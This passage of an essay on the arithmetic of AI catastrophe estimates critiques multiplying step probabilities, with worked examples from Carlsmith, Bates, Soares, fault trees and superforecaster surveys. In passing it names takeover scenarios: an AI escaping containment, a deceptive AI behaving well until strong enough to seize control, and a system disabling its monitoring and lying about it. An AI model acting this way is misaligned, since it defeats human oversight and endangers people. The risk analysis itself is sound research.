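That seems the right amount of trust for a sample of about ten people. The reviewers were also giving conditional probabilities, so two of them could each condition correctly within their own picture of the world and still disagree in the same direction on every premise. The correlations therefore suggest that people bring a general outlook to all six questions, but don't show that anyone made a mistake.

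The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that people judge many questions using the same few habits of thought. For instance, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps is likely to think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over. People find it hard to revise such habits in response to an event they have only imagined, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in Silver's forecast.

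The author thinks a problem remains even for people who have allowed for all their own habits. They are usually estimating the risk because somebody disagrees with them, and each step that surprises them is evidence that the other person understands something they don't. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, despite having learned nothing new about Boeing.

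The post supports this with a result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. Suppose a simple program prints a series of statements, none of which contradicts what the reasoner already accepts. The more of these statements the reasoner supposes to be true, the closer its probability for the next one gets to 100%. This holds even if none of the statements follows from the others, because the reasoner comes to trust the program without knowing how it works.

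This is a good reason to expect conditional probabilities to rise along a chain, but it describes the long run and doesn't give a figure for a chain of five or six steps. It also applies only when all the statements come from one source. A harm chain is similar to that case if a single theory of AI predicted every step in advance, but much less similar if a sceptic assembled the steps.

### Mixing the forecasters

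In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) used a survey to argue that the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably lower than most people who worry about it believe. Forty-two people from online communities interested in the subject answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, each conditional on the ones before. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. The average answer to a direct question about the overall probability was 23.2%.

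Bates thought these averages hid too much uncertainty, and replaced them with a simulation. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half the products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised the results with a best estimate of 1.6%.

The results tend to be low because high answers to the other questions can't offset one very low answer. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth and final answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

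The simulation samples each step independently, without tracking who gave which answer, so it can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether AI could take over. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

A commenter on the essay used two imaginary forecasters to show how much this can matter. Aida gives each of six steps to catastrophe a 10% chance, for a total of one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance of catastrophe at about 47%. But if a computer picks the probability for each step at random from Aida's or Bjorn's, it will use at least one of Aida's in 63 cases out of 64, and the product will then be below 10%. The average over all the cases is 2.6%.

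The actual survey respondents were less consistent than Aida and Bjorn. In the discussion under the essay, Bates recalculated the results, keeping each person's six answers together.

| Way of combining the answers | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn independently | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Independent sampling cuts the ordinary average nearly in half. For two steps with uncertain probabilities X and Y, the average of the product is

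E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E stands for the average and Cov, the covariance, is positive when high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Drawing the answers independently removes the covariance. Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain a little of the gap. Bates didn't think a factor of two was fatal to an argument about uncertainties of a factor of ten or more, and that is reasonable as far as it goes.

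The choice of average makes a bigger difference. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which means Bates in effect multiplied the odds from all 5,000 simulations and took the 5,000th root. Very low results pull this kind of average down far. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the average to about 7%.

Several commenters defended the geometric mean as a way to pool different forecasters' opinions. But it gives the wrong answer if the simulations represent different worlds we might be living in, which is how Bates describes them. In the two-worlds example, the chain has a 59% probability in the lax world and 0.24% in the careful one. The true probability is 19.8%, the average of the two weighted by the probability of each world, while the geometric mean of odds gives 2.0%.

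The same example shows that Bates's central claim, that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, could be true without the overall risk being low. The careful world has a probability of two thirds, but the danger there is only about 1 in 400, so nearly all of the 19.8% overall risk comes from the lax world. Bates accepts that some worlds must be very dangerous to balance the many safe ones, and recommends spending much more on finding out which kind we are in. That advice also suits the official, because learning whether the world is lax or careful would change the estimate far more than more debate about step 3.

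It is less clear that a survey can reveal how many of the possible worlds are dangerous. One respondent might answer 50% because the outcome seems to depend on luck. Another might answer 50% because they think the problem is either very easy or almost impossible, and they don't know which. These respondents have quite different views about how likely a low-risk world is, but the simulation treats their answers as identical.

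## More than one route to the same harm

The researchers' five steps describe only one route from the laboratory finding to severe damage. Criminals could also steal the model and use it to attack a hospital, or a company could come to trust its advice so much that nobody checks it. So if the researchers' numbers are right, the five-step chain's probability of 3.1% is a lower bound on the risk of severe damage. An official who hears only that figure can't tell how much higher the risk might be.

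For two routes A and B, the probability that at least one of them occurs is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction corrects for counting the cases where both occur twice. With more routes, it is easier to find the probability that none of them occurs and subtract that from 1. If the routes are independent,

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose the researchers find four independent routes, each with a probability of 3.1%. The probability that none occurs is about 0.969⁴, or 88.1%, so the probability of the harm is 11.9%. If instead the four routes all occur together or not at all, the probability of the harm stays at 3.1%. If no two can occur together, it is the sum of the four probabilities, 12.5%.

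Compared with independence, a common cause makes it more likely that every step in a chain happens, but less likely that at least one of several routes leads to harm. In the two-worlds example, the chain has a 59% probability in the lax world, 0.24% in the careful one and 19.8% overall. Four such routes, independent within each world, give a 97% probability of harm in the lax world, 1% in the careful one and 33% overall. Treating them as four unrelated 19.8% risks would give 59%. The extra routes add less than unrelated ones would because they mostly lead to harm in the lax world, where the first route was already likely to.

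The researchers also need to check that a new route isn't already in the chain. In step 2, "someone" deploys the system where it could do damage. If "someone" includes a thief, the five steps already cover part of the risk from theft, and adding a separate route for theft would count that part twice.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, shows how much a narrowly worded step can leave out. An AI might take over the world without first becoming superintelligent and escaping from its creators, as it does in the usual story. Its creators might release it on purpose, to make money or keep up with competitors, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they are confident that it's safe. It might also stay officially confined while its owners follow all its advice, because the advice has never been wrong and nobody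 wants to risk their job by ignoring it. It also wouldn't have to be superintelligent if it were good enough at something like cyberwarfare or biological warfare. Sotala adds that presenting a single detailed scenario leads people to object, correctly, that it has too many specific details to be likely.

### Repeated tries

A single route can also have many chances to occur. If each try has probability *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

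1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each deployment of an AI system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster.

| Independent deployments | Probability of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

An official could reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 100,000 if there were only one deployment. With 100,000 deployments, a disaster is more likely than not.

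The 63% figure depends on what the 1 in 100,000 means. If disasters happen when unusual local circumstances coincide, such as a rare instruction and a careless administrator, then the deployments are roughly independent and the 63% figure roughly holds. But the 1 in 100,000 might instead be the researchers' estimate of the chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster wherever it was used. All the copies would then share the flaw or lack it, and the probability of a disaster would stay at 1 in 100,000 however many copies there were. Deployments of one model probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

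The same question applies to the original chain. When the researchers give step 3 a 50% chance, they have to say whether they mean one system in one company or any such system over the next ten years. A figure for one company is too low for an official who wants to know whether anyone will get hurt, even if every conditional probability behind it is right.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to combine steps and routes in one diagram. The harm, called the "top event", sits above the events that could cause it. An "and" gate means all the events under it must happen, and an "or" gate means any one of the events under it is enough. The analyst works upwards, using the chain rule at each "and" gate and the formula for the probability that at least one of several events happens at each "or" gate.

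Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one kind of disaster. In it, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it becomes far more intelligent than humans, and it takes control and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
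- attempts to contain it fail;
- people fail to make its goals safe;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

The top of the tree is therefore a conjunctive model, like Carlsmith's six premises, but there are alternatives lower down. A seed AI could have a new design, copy a whole human brain, or be of some other kind. Copying a brain is a chain of three steps, because someone has to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run it. If each step had a conditional probability of 50%, the brain route would have a probability of 12.5%. If a new design had a probability of 50%, other kinds had 10%, and the routes were independent, the probability of a seed AI would be 1 − 0.875 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 61%, compared with 50% for a chain that included only new designs.

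These numbers are invented. Barrett and Baum assigned none because they thought most of the probabilities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They also included branches marked "other" for routes nobody had identified. Such branches are useful reminders, since experiments suggest people often fail to notice what is missing from a fault tree.

The choice of gate can matter more than any of the probabilities. The tree includes four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether all four are necessary, so the gate is labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, which has a probability of 6.25%. If all four are necessary, safety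 fails when any of them does, which has a probability of 93.75%. An analyst who thought the two readings equally likely would estimate 50%.

Gates are easy to get wrong. The paper first describes containment as failing if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to confine the resulting superintelligence. The next sentence, meant as a restatement, requires the AI to become superintelligent *and* to be unconfined. If each barrier independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second fits the paper's definition of containment better, since either barrier alone would keep the AI from taking control.

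A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the same tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It multiplied the six probabilities at the top of the tree, but set three to 100% because they weren't part of the two men's dispute. One of the other three was the probability that containment fails. Bostrom thinks a dangerous AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it learns to deceive people, giving them time to contain it.

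Baum and colleagues combine the two experts' figures by taking a weighted average for each condition and then multiplying the averages. This has the same fault as Bates's simulation, because it mixes one expert's view of containment with the other's view of safe goals. Bostrom is more pessimistic on all three disputed conditions, so the result is lower than the average of the two experts' overall probabilities.

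Even a perfect version of ASI-PATH would give only a lower bound on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Barrett and Baum chose to model self-improving superintelligence and acknowledged that AI might cause great harm in other ways. Their *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017) includes a simpler tree that adds a branch for people building a superintelligence directly, without a seed AI, but has no branch for a disaster caused by a less capable system.

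### Routes that need different steps

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects using a single formula for every route that multiplies an AI's capability, its autonomy, its access to outside systems and so on. A zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero, which is wrong unless the harm can't happen without that factor. For example, a system with no autonomy would get a risk of zero even though it can still help a terrorist.

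They give each route its own list of factors instead. For an AI that acts against its developers' intentions, they list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment, and the weakness of safeguards. For deliberate misuse, they list only capability, access, the severity of the misuse, and the weakness of safeguards. A third route begins with failures inside an organisation, and a fourth with competition between developers. The routes can overlap, since competition might weaken the safeguards against all the others.

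Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these factors, and they leave the function that would combine the routes as a placeholder. So their paper gives a reason to distrust a universal product, but no number to replace it. The objection is also weaker against a product that covers a single route. For example, the loss-of-control index of Huang and colleagues is meant for one type of failure, and it would mislead mainly if someone used it to measure AI risk in general.

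Their accounting does show how a chain can miss an outcome that involves no disaster. They divide the risk of a permanent loss of humanity's future into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

The second part includes a future in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can never regain control. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10%, one catastrophe in ten leads to permanent loss, and permanent loss without a catastrophe has a probability of 2%. The total probability of permanent loss is then 3%, but a chain with "a catastrophe happens" as one of its steps would give only 1%.

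*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route that is hard to fit into a single chain. On its "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many sources affect different parts of society and make one another worse, slowly weakening society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, on which a single source, a superintelligent system, causes a sudden catastrophe that quickly affects everything.

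Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices have given hackers a way into important networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

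The running example would leave out most of this because its fifth step requires severe damage. An incident that costs one company some money doesn't meet that requirement, so it contributes nothing to the 3.1%. On the accumulative hypothesis, thousands of such incidents could help cause a collapse even if none of them completed the chain.

The scenario makes this route easier to imagine, but it is a thought experiment and gives little evidence of how likely the route is. It also combines many specific events, so this particular version must be much less probable than accumulative collapse in general. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence for collapse without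 recovery, since the world recovered from the economic and social disruption. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of how the smaller harms interact, which would be a better basis for estimating the probability of collapse.

### The argument that ruin is disjunctive

Some people think a list of alternative routes can support a very high estimate. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the probability of ruin from artificial general intelligence above 90% within our lifetimes. He thinks survival requires a long series of unlikely events, though people kept telling him that his fears required one. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and had criticised Carlsmith's six-premise argument the year before.

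His list of things that must go right has three parts. The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. For example, a leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study. The organisation that builds the first AGI has to care about safety in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep the technology from leaking. If survival requires all of these, failing at any one of them leads to ruin.

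Soares expected readers to accuse him of the "dual" of the multiple-stage fallacy, because he was multiplying the chances of many things going right as though they were unrelated. He agrees that they are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If people solve one problem, they are more likely to solve the rest. So his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence, however many problems he lists.

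A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose survival has ten requirements and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it meets each one with probability 90%. Otherwise it meets each with probability 30%. The average chance of meeting any one requirement is 36%, and raising that to the tenth power gives a 0.004% chance of survival. The correct figure is 3.5%, almost a thousand times higher, but the probability of ruin is still 96.5%. Nearly all of the 3.5% comes from the case where humanity is competent, so the result depends mainly on the 10% chance of that case and hardly at all on the number of requirements.

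Soares says much the same about his own view. The one thing he knows of that would overturn it is humanity quickly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main evidence against this is the American response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing. One critic replied that the Department of Defense would be more likely to handle a threat from AGI, and that it seems much more competent. The critic also complained that the post lists many things Soares believes have to go right, but gives few mechanisms or counter-considerations. This seems fair, since Soares usually gives no argument that survival requires a particular item. He presents the post as a toy model to explain his view.

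A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list also leaves out a step. Even if people fail to align an early AGI, ruin follows only if it can defeat them. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and gave the example of the board game Go, where AI went from first beating a professional to being unbeatable in about a year. Ruin in Soares's model still requires both that something goes wrong and that the AI wins. If the AI had a 50% chance of winning, ruin couldn't be more than 50% likely, however many things could go wrong.

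The same kind of inflation can affect any list of routes to a harm, and one critic has called it a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a probability of 1%. The probability of the harm is then about 18%, but someone reluctant to assign less than 10% to anything that sounds possible will get about 88%. Counting one route twice under different names, or treating routes with a common cause as independent, raises the estimate further.

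This error may be harder to catch than the original. Someone who multiplies step probabilities has to write them down, so readers can challenge them. The critic notes that people seldom do the calculation for routes, and simply say that the case for a risk "is disjunctive". That could describe a total of 18% or 88%. A disjunctive argument makes this error only if it overestimates the routes, so the remedy is to ask how likely each route is and how the routes overlap.

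### When one safeguard is enough

A list of safeguards can turn the same problem back into a chain of steps. This happens when any one safeguard would be enough to save us, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. On Soares's list, survival needs every safeguard, so each failure is by itself a route to catastrophe.

The model of four protections that Grossi examined (scientific barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight) is of the first kind. It comes from *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years and treat each protection as a "survival story". They compare the model to tossing up to four biased coins, one for each story. Humanity is saved as soon as one coin lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails.

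The table shows results for some imaginary people. The figure for each story is the probability that the story saves humanity, given that the earlier ones failed.

| Outlook | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
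| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues stress how far apart the results are. They say that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that factor applies to the chance of destruction, which is higher for the pessimist. The chance of survival is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a factor of about three.

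The paper concludes that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI, which leaves a 20% chance that it will appear. To keep the overall risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but confidence of 80% and 75% doesn't seem extreme. Someone who raised both to 90% would get a risk of 1%. The claim that the risk is at least 5% therefore depends on the paper's separate objections to each story, such as the difficulty of getting competing countries to agree to a ban.

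The long time frame strengthens that objection, because a ban has to survive many attempts to break it. If a ban had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, independently of other years, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues hope that focusing on survival will shift the burden of proof. Stories about AI destroying humanity tend to sound speculative, but people who dismiss them are relying on a survival story that may be just as speculative. This is a useful challenge to an official who finds the five-step chain far-fetched. It doesn't avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, though, because each extra safeguard is another thing that has to fail before the catastrophe happens. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a category for other survival stories. A moderate optimist who gave that category a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%,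 and one who thought of ten safeguards and gave each a 50% chance would arrive at 0.1%, just as the researchers did with ten steps.

Multiplying the safeguards' chances of failure also assumes that each safeguard could prevent the harm by itself, which is what Dung and Mai mean when they call safety techniques redundant. A safeguard may be sufficient by itself and still have several requirements. Oversight, for instance, works only if people detect a dangerous system, recognise the danger and manage to shut the system down. Soares accepts that a good enough technical solution might make some of his other requirements unnecessary.

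Suppose there are four safeguards, each needs three things to go right, and each of these twelve things independently has an 80% chance of going right. Each safeguard then has a 51% chance of working. The probability of catastrophe is 5.7% if one working safeguard is enough to prevent it, and 93.1% if all four are needed.

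## How many steps an argument really has

When a colleague turned the researchers' five steps into ten, the estimate fell from 3.1% to 0.1%, although nobody had learned anything new. A sound estimate would have stayed the same. This suggests that any estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of steps can be tested by dividing the same path differently, estimating again, and seeing whether the answer changes.

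### The re-division test

The chain rule explains why the answer should stay the same. If a step S happens exactly when two smaller events S₁ and S₂ both happen, then

P(S) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁),

where every probability is also conditional on the steps before S. Neither factor can be smaller than P(S). Someone who splits a 50% step must therefore end up with two parts that are each at least 50% likely. If the parts are equally likely, each must be about 71%. Researchers who give both parts 50% have cut the probability of the original step to 25%, probably without meaning to.

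In the two-worlds example, the five-step chain had a true probability of 19.8%. The table shows how confident the researchers must be in each step to keep the chain's overall probability at 19.8% if they divide it into equally likely steps.

| Number of steps | Probability each step needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 92% |

Assigning 85% to each of ten steps expresses the same opinion as assigning 72% to each of five, and either way the probability of harm is about one in five. An official might still think that someone who gives the ten 85% estimates is overconfident.

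The test works only if both lists describe the same path, and people can easily narrow a path while dividing it. Suppose the researchers replace step 3, in which the system misbehaves, with two steps: the system disables its monitoring, and then it makes false statements about having done so. If disabling the monitoring is enough to cause the damage, the new list leaves out some cases the old one covered, and its lower probability is correct only for that narrower event.

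Passing the test also doesn't make an estimate right. In the two-worlds example, a researcher who answers 3.1% however the chain is divided is consistent but still wrong by a factor of six. The two estimates have to be made independently, because someone who remembers the first answer can choose the new numbers to match it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report suits the test because it presents the same argument at two lengths. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which loosely means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans, and understand the world well enough to predict what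 they could do with power over people.

| Premise, in plain words | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
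| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

He gives reasons for most of the numbers, and some of them show him conditioning on the earlier premises. He says that the chance of trillion-dollar damage "goes up a lot" once people have strong incentives to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to make. He goes no higher than 65% partly because he expects smaller accidents first, which people may respond to. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he sees a very big difference between that and the end of human control. But he also thinks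 a world that has suffered that much damage from AI is in serious trouble, so he puts the chance that such damage leads to the end of human control at 40%.

Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. His low-end inputs give about 1% and his high-end inputs about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. Moderate changes to the premises are enough to produce this range. Six premises multiply to about 5% if each is 61% likely, about 10% if each is 68% likely, and about 40% if each is 86% likely. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't say how much of the increase came from each premise.

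The report also warns of much the same three biases Yudkowsky described: poor conditioning, reluctance to give very high probabilities, and overlooked routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his argument overlooks some routes, which makes his 5% a lower bound. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive.

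But he also warns that someone who squeezes an argument into very few premises, or just forecasts the conclusion, may overlook how many things the conclusion requires. Some events do need many conditions to hold, and finding a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better. He thinks it might even be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements hidden in the existing ones, though he didn't try it.

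### Does the 5% pass?

To guard against these biases, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three premises in an appendix. He gives a 65% chance that the systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, a 35% chance that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 20% chance that the dangerous ones will then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%.

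The short version of Carlsmith's argument drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers everything in the long version and a little more. Its probability should therefore be slightly higher than the long version's 5.1%, but it is slightly lower. The discrepancy is minor, because Carlsmith rounds his inputs to the nearest 5%, and giving the last premise 25% instead of 20% would have produced 5.7%.

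The agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates weren't independent. Carlsmith says he tried to make his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He doubts that the exercise does much to remove the biases. It shows that he noticed the problem and adjusted for it, but not what he would have estimated if he had started with three premises and never seen the six.

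Other people have put their own numbers into the same six premises. Rohin Shah reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he did so without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he raised to about 4% after deciding he had underestimated the chance of trillion-dollar damage. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but thought the difference between them was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. If a list of six premises tends to produce low answers, it would have affected both estimates, because Shah used Carlsmith's list.

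In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to a larger group made up of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records (Carlsmith, 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). Their median probabilities for the premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. But their median probability for all six being true was 1%, about five times as high.

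The product of the median step estimates can differ from the median overall estimate even if every forecaster is consistent, so this result does not by itself show that the forecasters failed the test. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps. Ann gives 100% and 10%, Bob gives 10% and 100%, and Cath gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But Ann and Bob each put the whole chain at 10% and Cath puts it at 1%, so the median overall estimate is 10%.

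The survey also included a better version of the test, which asked each forecaster whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the conclusion directly, and if so in which direction. Comparing the two figures for each person avoids the problem with medians, although someone who has just worked through six premises can't easily forget them when making the direct estimate.

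The same group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if that happens, out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the 0.2% estimate. The estimate with fewer steps was higher, but it also allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe, so the two estimates don't cover the same path.

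The breakdown was more useful for showing where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. On the superforecasters' figures, the first three premises have a 42% chance of all being true, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's. But they put the chance that the last three would follow at only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith said their results had changed his view somewhat but not heavily, and he gave no new estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on long-term questions. He also regards the final premise, about whether losing power would be a catastrophe, as largely a matter of philosophy.

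### Soares's objection

The most detailed criticism of Carlsmith's method came from Soares, who thought the risk was far higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he says that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps end up with a probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy.

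The 5% figure is weak evidence for this, because people can arrive at a number between 1.6% and 12.5% for many reasons. And if Carlsmith had drifted towards 50% for every premise, his short version would have given a probability eight times as high as his long one.

Soares had a better argument about how confidence should change along the chain. If the first one or two steps that somebody named in advance come true, the reasoning behind them was probably at least partly right. We should then worry less that the whole picture is wrong, and the probabilities of the later steps should become so high, he says, that the total "could not be driven down further by someone decomposing the claim". This restates the re-division test.

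Carlsmith raises this kind of worry in his report, saying that his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities, which is reasonable if he did so only once. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the whole picture is misguided. Applying that once leaves 80% of the original estimate, but taking a fifth off each of the six premises leaves only 26%. The report doesn't give enough detail to show how he divided the allowance.

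Soares then tested himself. He had given the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that he would get a lower answer with six premises, and quickly wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy either.

His numbers do fail the test, but only about half of the drop comes from dividing the argument into more steps. The other half arises because he gave 95% to safe systems being much harder to build in the short version, but 90% to the same claim in the long version. The long version added the condition that there are strong incentives, but he had just said those were certain, so the condition should have made no difference. If he had stayed at 95%, the six-premise total would have been 73%. The remaining drop, from 77% to 73%, comes from replacing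 a single 95% for the final catastrophe with two steps of 95% and one of 100%. This is the effect Soares was describing, but it is small enough to be an accident, since all the estimates were rounded to the nearest 5%.

### Turning the argument round

Carlsmith's appendix also words the six premises positively, as ways for things to turn out well. The first is that it won't be possible to build the systems by 2070 (35%), and the second is that, if it is possible, there won't be strong incentives to build them (20%). Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any of the six statements is true, which has a probability of 95%. Each premise's probability is the original subtracted from 100%, so the result necessarily matches the original estimate.

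Soares was not reassured by the positive version because it is disjunctive, meaning that any one true statement is enough to avoid catastrophe. Someone who gives every statement 50% will get a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the same 1.6% risk as before, so middling answers produce the same error with either wording.

Carlsmith replied that he had a different bias in mind. Some people think scepticism is a virtue, and so give low probabilities to any claim. The positive wording does expose this bias, because someone who answers 30% to every statement gets a catastrophe risk of 0.07% from the negative version and 11.8% from the positive one, and would notice the discrepancy. Someone who answers 50% every time would not notice a problem, because both versions give the same risk.

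Soares instead wanted a list of things that all have to go right. For example, he suggested that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares said these weren't his own numbers.) He thinks people should write down lists for both catastrophe and survival, and then reconcile them.

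If someone gives 50% to each of Carlsmith's six premises for catastrophe and 50% to each of Soares's three requirements for survival, they get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and a 12.5% chance of survival, which leaves 86% unexplained. To account for the rest, they have to think about futures that fit neither list, such as one where people have little time to prepare but the dangerous systems never do much damage.

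Carlsmith found the example helpful, but pointed out that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three things. Humanity would surely have some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with researchers who are only moderately competent. If it survived 40% of the time when at least one requirement was missing, the overall chance of survival would be 53.5% instead of 22.5%. Soares allowed for something similar in his 2022 post on why he expects ruin. Humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI.

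### "True conjunctiveness"

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims really do have many parts. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is right to split this prediction up and multiply very small probabilities, because calling it a single event wouldn't make it more likely. He thinks every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that a good list of premises neither overstates nor understates it.

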